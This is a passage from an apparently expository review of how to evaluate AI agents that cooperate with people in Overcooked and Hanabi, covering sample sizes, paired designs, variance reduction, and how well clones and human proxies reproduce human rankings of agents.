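Each agent in *CooT*'s study played 288 games, eight with each of 36 people. Treating these as 288 independent observations would overstate the evidence, because a skilled player raises all eight scores. Eight games with one person provide much more information about that person than about other players.

The size of the problem depends on ρ, the share of the variance in an agent's scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If n people play m games each, their games are worth

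n·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent games. With 36 people and ρ = 0.5, one game each is worth 36 independent games, two are worth 48, four are worth 58 and eight are worth 64. Even an unlimited number of games with the same people would be worth only 72. Doubling the number of people would achieve the same with a single game each.

A simple remedy is to average each person's games with an agent and analyse the averages, so that 36 people provide 36 numbers per agent. A mixed-effects model is a more flexible alternative. It estimates the differences between people, between seeds and between agents together. If two people play in one team with an AI agent, as in part of *Beyond Partner Diversity*, the team is the unit of analysis, because both people share one score.

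Published tests don't always account for this. The 2019 study compared three groups of people, each paired with a different agent. Its test had 224 degrees of freedom for error, which is roughly the number of independent observations left for estimating the noise. With one observation per person, 60 people in three groups would give only 57. The test apparently treated each person's five games as independent, so its p-values of 0.01 and 0.06 are probably both too low.

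Chaudhary and colleagues report a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁸¹ for one comparison between two agents. Their 40 participants played one round with each agent, which gives at most 40 games per agent. With so few games, a t-test can produce this p-value only if the two averages are more than 1,700 standard errors apart, which is impossible in practice. Two other p-values in the same table are below 10⁻⁴⁰, so a typing error is an unlikely explanation. The tests almost certainly treated something much smaller than a game, perhaps a single timestep, as a separate data point. The agents may still differ as reported, but the p-values don't show how likely the same result would be with 40 new people.

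### How many people does a comparison need?

Suppose n people play one game each with agent A, another n people play one game each with agent B, and scores have a standard deviation of σ in both groups. Each group's average has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between the averages has a variance of 2σ²/n and a standard error of σ√(2/n).

By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. This limits false alarms to 5% when the agents are equally good. But if the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, random variation will push the observed difference below the threshold half the time. To have an 80% chance of finding it, the true difference δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

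δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

The number of people grows with the square of σ/δ, so finding a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

One available value of σ for Hanabi is 1.86 points, the standard deviation of scores in the two-player human games that Dizdarević and colleagues published. With that value, detecting a half-point difference between two agents takes about 217 games per agent, or 434 people in total if each person plays once.

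Scores probably vary more for teams of a person and an AI agent than in the published games between people with shared conventions. Those games average about 23 of 25 points and include no zeros, so their spread is small. A mixed team is more likely to misread hints and lose its third life, which gives a score of zero, about 20 points below the other games.

Suppose a mixed team loses 5% of its games and averages 20 points in the rest, with the same standard deviation of 1.86. The standard deviation across all games rises to 4.7 points, and the study needs more than six times as many games.

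| Difference to detect | Games per agent if σ = 1.86 | Games per agent with 5% lost games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 868 | 5,591 |
| 0.5 points | 217 | 1,398 |
| 1 point | 55 | 350 |
| 2 points | 14 | 88 |

Differences between agents are no easier to detect in Overcooked. In Yu and colleagues' study, live scores on the Distant Tomato layout had standard deviations of about 60 to 80 points. With a standard deviation of 70, detecting a difference of one soup takes about 190 people per agent if each person plays one game. None of the studies in the table above had close to that many participants, so a live study that finds no significant difference between two agents is often weak evidence that they perform equally well.

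Comparing more agents increases the required n further, because each extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive. Chaudhary and colleagues made ten comparisons and lowered their significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 to compensate. This replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.81 and increases n by about 70%.

### One agent per person or all of them?

The 2019 study paired each person with a single agent, so experience with one agent could not affect anyone's play with another. But differences between people then affect the comparison between agents, because one group may contain better players.

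If every person plays with both agents, the researcher can subtract one score from the other, and the person's general skill cancels out. Let r be the correlation between a person's scores with the two agents. The difference between the two scores has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r), and the required number of people is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²(1 − r)/δ²

In the Hanabi example with σ = 1.86 and δ = 0.5, a study that tests each agent with a separate group needs 434 people in total. If everyone plays once with each agent, 217 people are enough even if their two scores are uncorrelated, because each person provides two games. With a correlation of 0.5 the number falls to 109, and with 0.8 it falls to 44.

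The correlation depends on how much of the variation comes from general skill. Suppose the standard deviations in an Overcooked layout are 40 points for skill, 15 for the fit between person and agent, and 20 for chance. The correlation is then 1,600/2,225, or 0.72. Detecting a difference of one soup takes a total of 176 people if each plays with only one agent, but only 25 if each plays with both. If each person plays four games with each agent instead of one, 13 people are enough. Extra games average out chance but not fit, so the returns diminish here too.

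The savings from having each participant play with every agent disappear if the analysis ignores the pairing. Zhang and colleagues had every participant play with all six agents, but compared the scores with Welch's t-test, which treats them as separate groups. They used a paired test for the questionnaires. If skilled players score well with every agent, the unpaired test understates the evidence for differences between agents. The main differences were large enough to be significant anyway, but the test could have missed smaller ones.

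When each person plays with several agents, habits learned with one can carry over to the next. A person who has just spent eight rounds with an agent that always goes anticlockwise may plan their own route to suit it, then collide with the next agent. Counterbalancing the order spreads such effects over all the agents but does not remove them, so an agent's average can depend on which other agents are in the study. It is also harder to call players strangers to an agent if they have already practised with five similar ones.

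Li and colleagues had each student play with the COLE agent and one of four other agents, which kept the session to ten games. The comparison between COLE and each of the four is paired, but uses only about a quarter of the students. Comparisons among the four are between separate groups of students, so they are much less precise.

For most studies, it is better to have everyone play with every agent, because this takes a seventh as many people and carry-over would have to be severe to outweigh that. The exception is a study of first encounters, where only each person's first game counts.

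### Using identical decks

In Hanabi, researchers can control one source of chance, the shuffle. A deck with all its 1s near the bottom is hard for any team. If agent A gets easier decks than agent B, A's average score rises even if A plays no better.

Tournament bridge solves this problem by having every table play the same deals. A Hanabi study can likewise shuffle 100 decks in advance and use each one with both agents. The researcher then compares the two scores on each deck, and the deck's difficulty cancels out just as a person's skill does. If the deck accounts for 30% of the variance and each game has a different player, the number of games per agent falls from 217 to 152.

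One person shouldn't play the same deck twice, because they may remember the cards. Swapping the decks between two people avoids this:

| | Deck 1 | Deck 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Agent A | Agent B |
| Person 2 | Agent B | Agent A |

Each person and each deck appears once with each agent, so both skill and difficulty cancel out of the comparison.

The gain is limited because two games with the same deck soon have little in common except the order of the remaining cards. They begin with the same hands, but once one team plays a card where the other gives a hint, the next card goes to a different player in each game.

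### Control variates

A researcher can also adjust for luck without repeating any decks. A control variate is a quantity that correlates with the score and has a known average. For Hanabi, it could be the average score C that human proxies reach when they play the same deck many times. Simulating thousands of random decks gives the overall average of C with almost no error. The adjusted score is

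adjusted score = Y − β(C − average of C)

Here Y is the score of the human game, and β is how much Y changes on average when C changes by one point. If β is 0.8 and a deck is 2 points easier than average for the proxies, the adjustment takes 1.6 points off the score. The adjustments average zero over many decks, so they don't push the average score up or down.

With the best β, the variance falls to (1 − r²)σ², where r is now the correlation between Y and C. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of games needed by a quarter, from 217 to 163, and a correlation of 0.7 by about half. If both agents already play the same decks, this adjustment adds little because deck difficulty has cancelled out.

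The same idea works for differences in skill. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, participants played two games alone in each layout before they met the agents. If solo scores correlate at 0.6 with later team scores, adjusting for them reduces the number of people needed by 36% in a study with one agent per person. The solo games have to come before the first game with an agent, because otherwise the adjustment may remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

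### Correcting many proxy games with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that can combine proxy games with live ones. It uses many cheap proxy games to make the estimate more precise and a small number of live games to measure how wrong the proxy results are.

Suppose an agent plays 10,000 Hanabi games with a proxy, each with a different deck, and averages 20.0 points. It also plays 100 random decks with people and averages 17.5. On the same 100 decks, it averages 19.6 with the proxy, which is 2.1 points higher than with people. The corrected estimate for people is 20.0 − 2.1 = 17.9. This is higher than the plain human average of 17.5 because the 100 decks were harder than usual, as the lower proxy score on them shows.

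The estimate is unbiased however bad the proxy is, provided the people and decks in the live games are a random sample of those that matter. A bad proxy only makes it less precise. With n human games and a very large number of proxy games, the variance of the corrected estimate is

(σ_h² + σ_p² − 2rσ_hσ_p)/n

Here σ_h and σ_p are the standard deviations of the human and proxy scores, and r is the correlation between them on the same decks. If both standard deviations equal σ, the variance simplifies to 2(1 − r)σ²/n. The human games alone would give σ²/n, so the correction reduces noise if r is above 0.5 and adds noise if r is below 0.5.

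Weighting the proxy scores solves this problem. If the researcher multiplies every proxy score by the best weight, which is r when the standard deviations are equal, the variance becomes (1 − r²)σ²/n. This is the same as using the proxy score as a control variate. The table shows the variance relative to using the human games alone.

| Correlation between human and proxy scores | Unweighted correction | Best weight |
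|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

With the best weight, a proxy never makes the estimate less precise, but a researcher has to estimate that weight from the same small number of human games, which reduces precision slightly. The proxy reduces the number of human games needed only modestly unless the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.5, a study needs 75 human games instead of 100.

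This correlation is between individual games with one agent. It differs from the rank correlation between evaluations, and either can be high while the other is low. For example, a proxy might rank five agents correctly but fail to predict which decks will go badly with people.

A comparison of two agents needs a proxy that predicts the *difference* between their scores on each deck, which is harder than predicting each agent's score. A deck with badly placed 1s lowers both agents' scores with people and with proxies. This produces a high correlation for each agent separately but doesn't show which agent copes better. If a study already uses identical decks, proxy games may lose much of their benefit.

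### Why this is harder in Overcooked

Every Overcooked game on a given layout starts with the same kitchen and the same two starting positions, and there is no shuffled deck. Once the layout, the starting position and the trained agent are fixed, the remaining variation comes from the person and from chance events during the game. A clone that represents an average player shares neither of these, so its score in game 17 is uncorrelated with the score of the person who played game 17, and the unweighted correction doubles the variance.

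One way round this is to vary the kitchen, much as a deck varies the hands in a card game. Zhang and colleagues generated 100 new kitchens for their tests with AI partners. If live players and clones used the same large set of kitchens, a cramped one would presumably lower both scores and create the correlation that the method needs. However, this would measure average performance over many kitchens and would not make a result for Counter Circuit more precise.

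Differences between trained agents can also make clone and human scores correlate. If some seeds of a method produce poor agents, both people and clones will probably score badly with them. A researcher could test 50 seeds with a clone and eight of them with people, then use the clone's scores to correct for an unusually good or bad set of eight. This would reduce the error from testing only eight seeds with people, which recruiting more people cannot do, but it would require training 42 more agents.

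A clone could also imitate the individual player. The researcher would record a few practice games, fit the clone's skill and style to them, and simulate that person's games with each agent. Agents may be able to pick up some of this information. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the agent's internal estimate of its partner's skill was loosely related to how much Overcooked experience people said they had. That may not be enough, because when everyone plays with every agent, differences in general skill already cancel out of the comparison between agents. The clone would have to predict which agent suits which person.

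## In Overcooked, do clones rank agents as people do?

Results with clones and results with people usually agree when one agent is far better than another, but they agree less reliably on the order of several good agents. Evidence on that order is limited because most studies compare a handful of agents and report mainly which one did best.

### The 2019 comparison

Carroll and colleagues tested whether a best response to a clone would outscore two agents trained without human data, one by self-play and one by population-based training. When paired with the test clone, the best response clearly outscored both. The other two agents struggled to score even as much as a plain clone in the same role.

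The best response, which won with the clone, also won with 60 people, but by a smaller margin. It led in three of the five layouts and was about level with the better rival in the other two. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between agents with the variation between games, gave F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01. This implies that the choice of agent accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores left after allowing for layout and starting position.

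The clone did expose at least one real fault. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot. If its partner filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for someone to deliver soup from the top one. Carroll and colleagues saw similar failures with clones and with people. People use both pots, and the best-response agent had learned to do the same.

They think the size of the lead depended on how good the clones were. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one starting position of Asymmetric Advantages, the clone was a good model of people and the reinforcement learning worked well, so the best response beat both rivals. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model, and the agent learned to expect the wrong behaviour. The test clones for those two layouts probably had many of the same faults, so they were unlikely to reveal the problem.

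Three agents can be ranked in only six orders, so even a perfect match between the clone's ranking and people's would happen by chance one time in six.

### A comparison of whole rankings

Wang and colleagues, who built ZSC-Eval, ranked five agents using human partners and three kinds of substitute partner. The generated partners come from ZSC-Eval and were trained on varied rewards. The table gives each agent's rank, where 1 is best, and the rank correlation between each substitute's ranking and the one from human partners.

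| Layout | Partner | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Coordination Ring | Clone | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring | Generated partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
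| Counter Circuit | Clone | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Counter Circuit | Generated partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

The last column is Spearman's rank correlation,

r = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two places. With the clone in Counter Circuit, HSP and MEP are each two places out and the others match. Σd² is therefore 8, and r is 1 − 48/120 = 0.60.

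Despite a moderate correlation of 0.60, the clone ranked people's top three agents in reverse order. People did best with HSP, then FCP, then MEP, so a developer who used the clone to choose an agent would have picked MEP instead of HSP.

The human ranking comes from a study in which Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people and kept the data from 145. Each person played one game of 400 timesteps with each of seven agents in each layout, in random order, for a total of 2,030 games. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 points because some people and agents fit together better than others, and 20 points because of chance. The difference between two agents' averages then has a standard error of about 3 points, so a study of this size would almost certainly rank two agents correctly if their true averages were 10 points apart.

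The table ranks only five of the seven agents that people played with. Including the other two would have made the test considerably stronger.

### How little five agents can prove

Five agents can finish in 120 different orders. Five of these orders have a correlation of at least 0.90 with any given ranking: the identical order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours. A random order would therefore do at least as well as the clone did in Coordination Ring with probability 5/120, or 0.042. Twenty-one orders have a correlation of at least 0.60, which gives a probability of 0.175. Both probabilities are exact one-sided p-values.

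The self-play agent also makes the agreement look better than it is, because it came last with every kind of partner in both layouts. Two rankings with the same agent last and the other four in random order have an average correlation of 0.50, and the clone's 0.60 in Counter Circuit is barely higher.

| Layout | Partner | Five agents | p | Without self-play | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Clone | 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.80 | 0.167 |
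| Coordination Ring | Generated partners | 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.80 | 0.167 |
| Coordination Ring | Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.117 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| Counter Circuit | Clone | 0.60 | 0.175 | 0.20 | 0.458 |
| Counter Circuit | Generated partners | 1.00 | 0.008 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| Counter Circuit | Self-play agents | 0.10 | 0.475 | −0.80 | 0.958 |

Removing the self-play agent lowers the clone's correlation in Counter Circuit from 0.60 to 0.20. If Wang and colleagues had instead added an agent that never moves, and it had come last with both the clone and people, the correlation would have risen to 0.77, even though the clone would have been no better at ordering the other agents. A rank correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which agents were ranked.

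Combining the two layouts strengthens the evidence somewhat. If they count as independent tests, the probability that a random ranking would match people's as well as the clone's did across both layouts is 0.017. Without the self-play agent, this rises to 0.15. The 0.017 figure is probably too low, because the same five training methods appear in both layouts.

These p-values also test only the hypothesis that a clone's ranking is unrelated to people's, which hardly anyone believes. Researchers want to know how closely the two rankings agree, and five agents are too few to show that. For a correlation of 0.60, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.60 to 0.97. The approximation is rough for so few agents, but the true agreement could clearly be excellent or non-existent. A correlation of 0.60 would need nine agents to reach one-sided significance at the 5% level.

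The evidence that the generated partners reproduce people's rankings better than the clone does is just as uncertain. The two matched people's rankings equally well in Coordination Ring. The generated partners did better in Counter Circuit, but only because of where HSP and MEP ranked. HSP also trains with partners much like the generated ones, which could have raised its rank with them. That would not have hurt the match in Counter Circuit, where HSP ranked first with people too, but in Coordination Ring it ranked second with the generated partners and third with people.

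Ranks also don't show how far apart the agents are. In Yu and colleagues' study of Counter Circuit, for example, HSP and MEP tied with the clone, but HSP did better with people. When two agents score about the same with a clone, a researcher can treat them as tied and test both with people. A clone that clearly ranks the wrong agent higher needs a different remedy. Publishing the scores and their margins of error alongside the ranks would show which problem a clone has.

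### Studies since 2025

Three recent studies tested their agents with both a clone and people. In each, the researchers were introducing a training method of their own.

| Study | Own agent with the clone | Own agent with people |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | First on all five layouts | First on all five layouts |
| Zhang and colleagues | First on average over five layouts | First across the two layouts tested |
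| Chaudhary and colleagues | First on both layouts tested | First on one layout, no significant lead on the other |

Kang and colleagues have the widest coverage, with seven methods tested on all five standard layouts. Their agent, State-Blocked Coordination, came first on every layout with both clones and people. They show the scores only in charts and don't report a rank correlation, so it is less clear whether clones and people agree on the rest of the ranking.

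Zhang and colleagues' agent learns in a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens, alongside a population of partners trained the same way. It had never trained on the five standard layouts, whereas most of its rivals had trained on each of them separately. It still ranked first with clones, and it ranked first with people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The study also included Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), a 2025 method from Jha and colleagues that trains a single self-play agent across many kitchens. Zhang and colleagues describe the earlier work as showing that this variety alone was enough for effective play with people, but in their own study CEC did worse with people than the new agent.

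Chaudhary and colleagues got different results with a clone than with people in the Counter Circuit layout. With the clone, their agent scored significantly higher than four rivals in both Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter, a harder layout where players can cook with onions or tomatoes. One rival was GAMMA, Liang and colleagues' method of training with partners from a generative model. With people, the new agent beat the previous best by 38% in Multi-Strategy Counter but had no significant lead over GAMMA in Counter Circuit.

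Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that both agents were close to the best possible score in Counter Circuit. If so, people's limited speed may have capped the scores, and one agent could outscore the other by more when paired with a clone that plays differently from people.

The study may also have been too small to detect a real lead. If half of the 40 participants played each layout, each agent had only about 20 games per layout. With the standard deviations assumed above, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a lead of about 22 points, or roughly one soup. It would probably have missed a lead of half a soup.

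*CooT* compared four agents in Coordination Ring by pairing each with generated partners and with people. It did not use a clone of human play; the agent called BC in its table is an ego agent that imitates the best responses to AI partners.

| Agent | Average score with generated partners | Average score with 36 people |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
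| BC | 26.2 | 51.0 |

The rank correlation is −0.40, but this is weak evidence that the generated partners disagree with people, and they agreed well in Wang and colleagues' study of the same layout. The top three agents were within 3 points of one another, while HSP's score had a standard deviation of 10 points across training runs, so their order with the generated partners is mostly noise. A random order of four agents would have a correlation of −0.40 or lower 37.5% of the time.

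BC's result is harder to dismiss, because BC scored 15 points less than HSP with the generated partners and 10 points more with people. The CooT agent also led by a large margin with people but not with the generated partners. This may be partly because people and the CooT agent adapted to each other over eight consecutive rounds, whereas each generated partner has a fixed policy. A developer who relied on the generated partners would have chosen HSP and given up 23 points per game with people.

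### Agreement on the winner

Two rankings are much more likely to share a winner by chance than to match in full. With seven agents, two unrelated rankings have the same winner one time in seven, but the same full order only one time in 5,040. Two rankings that share a winner but put the other six agents in opposite orders have a correlation of −0.25.

A comparison in which one agent has a large lead is an especially weak test of whether clones rank agents as people do. In cross-play on Coordination Ring, Kang and colleagues' agent averaged 316 points and the next best method 175. Almost any sensible partner would rank that agent first, even one that plays nothing like a person. Most developers need help with closer decisions, such as which of two versions of an agent to keep.

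Kang and colleagues also reported how many soups were delivered per game in the live study, averaged over all five layouts. These counts give some indication of how the other methods ranked with people. The table compares six methods on this count and on average cross-play score. E3T, the only method not introduced earlier, trains an agent with a partner that mixes the agent's own policy with random moves.

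| Method | Average cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| State-Blocked Coordination | 279 | 2.9 |
| FCP | 224 | 1.4 |
| Independent PPO | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |

Both columns have the same winner, but their rank correlation is only 0.03. Among the five other methods, it is −0.72.

This comparison is rough. The counts may include only the soups that the agent delivered, which would penalise an agent that leaves serving to the person. The result also depends on how the scores are averaged. Dividing each cross-play score by independent PPO's self-play score on the same layout, as Kang and colleagues do in their human study, changes the result from −0.72 to 0.15. Neither figure is evidence that clones and people agree on the ranking below the top agent.

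Selective publication could make the agreement on winners look even stronger. Suppose 360 research groups each compare a new agent with five old ones, and the clone's ranking is unrelated to people's. The new agent comes first with the clone in 60 projects, and in ten of these it also comes first with people. If journals publish only those ten, the clone and people agree on the winner in every published study. The other 50, which would have shown that the clone's ranking does not predict people's, remain unpublished.

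Nothing here proves that such selection has happened, and it can't be complete, because some papers reported results that didn't favour their own methods. Carroll and colleagues found a weaker effect with people, and Chaudhary and colleagues reported a layout where their lead disappeared. *CooT* ran its human study in a layout where its agent had come third of four with generated partners. Still, researchers who introduce an agent have an obvious reason to show it winning. Strouse and colleagues also found their own method, FCP, ahead with both new AI partners and people.

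Ordinary tuning has a milder version of the same effect. For each layout, Kang and colleagues chose two important settings of their method based on its scores with AI partners. This tuning makes the method more likely to outscore others in tests with AI partners, whether or not the tuning improves play with people.

Screening agents with a clone before the human study hides a different kind of error. If only the agents that do well with the clone are tested with people, researchers can discover that a favourite is disappointing, but not that a rejected agent would have been excellent. To find wrongly rejected agents, they have to test some that scored low with the clone, not only a self-play baseline that everyone expects to do badly.

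### The layout can change the order

With people, MEP did better than HSP in Coordination Ring but worse in Counter Circuit, so their ranking depends on the layout. Two studies support each result.

| Layout | Partner | Study | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | Wang and colleagues | MEP |
| Coordination Ring | People | *CooT* | MEP, 53.0 to 40.5 |
| Coordination Ring | Clone | Wang and colleagues | MEP |
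| Counter Circuit | People | Wang and colleagues | HSP |
| Counter Circuit | People | Yu and colleagues | HSP, 158.0 to 136.9 |
| Counter Circuit | Clone | Wang and colleagues | MEP |
| Counter Circuit | Clone | Yu and colleagues | Level, 107.4 to 108.8 |

The change did not appear in tests with the clone, probably because the clones seldom use the central counter, which hides HSP's skill at passing onions across it. Coordination Ring requires this skill less, so the clone's weakness matters less there. The two human studies of Coordination Ring are not fully independent, because *CooT* took its training partners from the collection Wang and colleagues had published.

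This pattern fits the 2019 finding that the clone is a poor model of people in Counter Circuit, and it is a good reason to trust clone rankings less in layouts where people pass things to each other. Forced Coordination, where passing is unavoidable, should have the same problem, and it may be worse there. But the live games in *CooT* and in the studies by Wang, Zhang, Chaudhary and their colleagues were all played in Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit or Multi-Strategy Counter. For the other standard layouts, the comparison with people rests mainly on Carroll and colleagues' three agents and Kang and colleagues' winner.

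Some layouts may not separate the agents. Wang and colleagues found that Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages did not distinguish the methods in their tests with generated partners, and that even plain self-play did well there. If five agents are equally good, their measured order is random, and even a perfect imitation of a person would have an average rank correlation of zero with people. A low correlation in such a layout therefore doesn't measure how well the clone imitates people.

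Wang and colleagues traced the problem to how much the cooks have to share. They made some kitchens more demanding by adding a narrow corridor or having the cooks pass ingredients in both directions, and others by adding recipes. Both changes widened the gaps between methods. With several recipes, training with a larger population of partners also had a visible benefit, which it had not had in the simpler kitchens.

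But whether a layout separates agents also depends on the agents and their partners. Kang and colleagues found large gaps in cross-play on the same two layouts.

| Layout | Lowest cross-play average of seven methods | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 (independent PPO) | 168 (State-Blocked Coordination) |
| Coordination Ring | 41 (independent PPO) | 316 (State-Blocked Coordination) |
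| Cramped Room | 165 (E3T) | 256 (State-Blocked Coordination) |
| Forced Coordination | 10 (independent PPO) | 160 (State-Blocked Coordination) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 64 (MEP) | 499 (independent PPO) |

Kang and colleagues left Asymmetric Advantages out of their main table, saying that methods generally score highly there in cross-play. Their full results include scores of 64, 226 and 240, so this is true of only some methods. MEP averaged 40 points even in self-play, which suggests that its training largely failed in that layout. If so, the test measures how well the researchers trained each method as much as how well the method coordinates.

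Plain self-play came last of the seven methods in three layouts, fifth in Cramped Room and first in Asymmetric Advantages, so an average over layouts depends heavily on which ones a researcher includes. A clone and people can also agree on such an average while disagreeing in individual layouts, if the disagreements cancel out. Comparing the rankings separately for each layout reveals these disagreements.

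### What a clone may really be testing

Even if a clone ranks agents correctly, it may do so without playing like a person. Carroll and colleagues considered this possibility in 2019. A clone acts more randomly than a trained self-play agent, so an agent trained with a clone encounters a wider range of situations. The best response to a clone might have won because of this broader experience, rather than because it had learned anything about people.

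Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely. They argued that population-based training should also make an agent more robust, but it had the same problems as self-play. Their planning agents can work out a plan from any situation, yet they too did much worse with a clone than with copies of themselves. But the population-trained agents might not have met enough variety, and the planners failed partly because they expected a partner to move as fast as possible. Carroll and colleagues accepted that training on a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

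OvercookedV2 (Gessler et al., 2025) makes the alternative much more plausible. Gessler and colleagues added situations that an unfamiliar partner might create to ordinary self-play training. Agents trained this way in separate runs, without any human data, worked together successfully in the original Overcooked layouts. Because unfamiliar situations seem to cause most of the failures between partners that have not trained together, they consider Overcooked a poor benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

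This would explain why plain self-play comes last whether the partner is a clone, a generated partner or a person. Almost any unfamiliar partner would disrupt the agent's routine and take it into situations it has never seen. Agents that cope with messy kitchens differ in subtler ways, such as whether they notice an onion on the counter, so ranking them requires a partner that behaves more like a person.

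If an Overcooked agent mostly needs robustness to unfamiliar situations, a clone can still help identify agents that lack it. But a clone's success at this would not carry over to games where the players have to interpret each other's behaviour.

OvercookedV2 is meant to be such a game. It adds chance events and gives the players different information, so one cook may know which soup the team needs while the other has to find out. Gessler and colleagues showed that broad experience of possible situations is no longer enough to coordinate well in this version. Some of their new kitchens require players to work out how to communicate during the game.

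The 2019 clones would be little use as partners in these kitchens. The people in the recordings could see everything, so they never had to ask for information or hint at it. A clone that responds only to the current state also couldn't use a hint its partner gave ten timesteps earlier. Researchers would need new recordings, a clone with memory, and a new comparison with live players. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing their own agent next on newer benchmarks with hidden information.

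## In Hanabi, do human proxies rank agents as people do?

Dizdarević and colleagues ranked nine Hanabi agents using human proxies but tested none of them with people. The closest evidence from live play is a 2022 experiment with two other agents. Which of the two ranked higher depended heavily on who the players were, and the proxies imitate an unusually skilled group.

Self-play can't rank the best agents, because they all score close to the maximum. The search program Ataraxos, from *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), averages 24.65 points out of 25 when it plays with copies of itself.

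### How a hint goes wrong

A misunderstanding in Overcooked usually wastes a few seconds, but in Hanabi it can end the game with a score of zero. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 recorded games in which 228 people played with one of three rule-based agents. Of those games, 57.4% ended because of a third misplay.

The agent Outer chose hints that gave the person new information. The other two agents, Intentional and Full, chose hints based on what the person should do next. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more of the possible cards in the person's hand, 39% compared with about 36% for the others. But when people played a card straight after a hint, the play failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% with each of the others. Many people probably took any hint as a request to play the card. Teams with Outer averaged 2.9 points, compared with 12.1 for teams with Intentional.

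A proxy can rank such agents correctly only if it misreads roughly the same hints as people do. One that reads hints too literally would make Outer look much better than it is.

### The challenge and its first results

In the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, by Dizdarević and colleagues, each agent gets one pre-registered run of 1,000 two-player games and 1,000 three-player games with the hidden proxies. The organisers' server runs the proxies and sends the agent only what a player at the table would see. The games are spread evenly over the proxies and the seats, and in some three-player games the agent fills two of the three seats. A public leaderboard then shows the mean and median scores.

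These are the two-player results. The last two rows are reference points that used the full private dataset.

| Agent | Human games used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Clone improved by reinforcement learning | Released games | 12.76 | 15 |
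| Self-play (independent PPO) | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the H-Group conventions | None | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 0 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 0 |
| Proxies with each other | Full dataset | 22.76 | 23 |
| Best response to a full-data clone | Full dataset | 22.59 | 23 |

With 1,000 games, chance has little effect on most of this order. Off-belief learning leads the best response to a clone by 1.6 points, several times the standard error of that difference. But each row gives the score of one trained agent, not of its training method in general. The organisers trained Fictitious Co-Play and independent PPO once each. For each of the three methods that used released games, they trained three agents and entered the one that best predicted human moves, which may not be the best partner.

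The challenge's blog, AH2AC2, lists the same initial results. All of them come from the organisers' own runs, so they don't yet show how well the challenge works when outside groups compete.

### Why the mean and the median disagree

Fictitious Co-Play has a slightly higher mean than Other-Play but a median 3 points lower. The likely reason is lost games. If a team loses a share z of its games and averages s points in the rest, then

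mean = (1 − z) · s

Dizdarević and colleagues don't give z for these agents, but the values below would fit their results.

| Agent | Games lost | Average in other games | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 32% | 20.5 | 13.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 15% | 16.5 | 14.0 |

On these figures, Other-Play is the better partner in games the team finishes, but it loses twice as many games. The median hardly reflects those losses, because even with a third of the games lost, the middle score comes from a game the team finished.

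The two means differ by only 0.1 points, and that difference would have a standard error of about 0.4, so they are effectively tied. The difference in medians is probably real. The mean is the better basis for a ranking under the published rules because it is the expected team score, but a mediocre partner and a good one that sometimes ruins the game can have the same mean.

Under partial scoring, Other-Play would probably score higher, because the team would keep its points after a third misplay. In a study by Fukushima and colleagues, the choice of rule reversed the order of two groups. Under strict scoring, human–AI teams averaged 7.2 points and simulated teams of rule-based agents averaged 10.7. Under partial scoring, the averages were 12.1 and 11.7.

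When told the conventions, DeepSeek-R1 had a median score of zero, so it lost at least half of its games. To reach a mean of 9.91, it must have averaged at least 19.8 in the games it didn't lose, which is close to the overall average of the best response to a clone. Readers can't see this from the mean alone, but they could if each agent's share of lost games were published next to its average score in the others.

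### Language models

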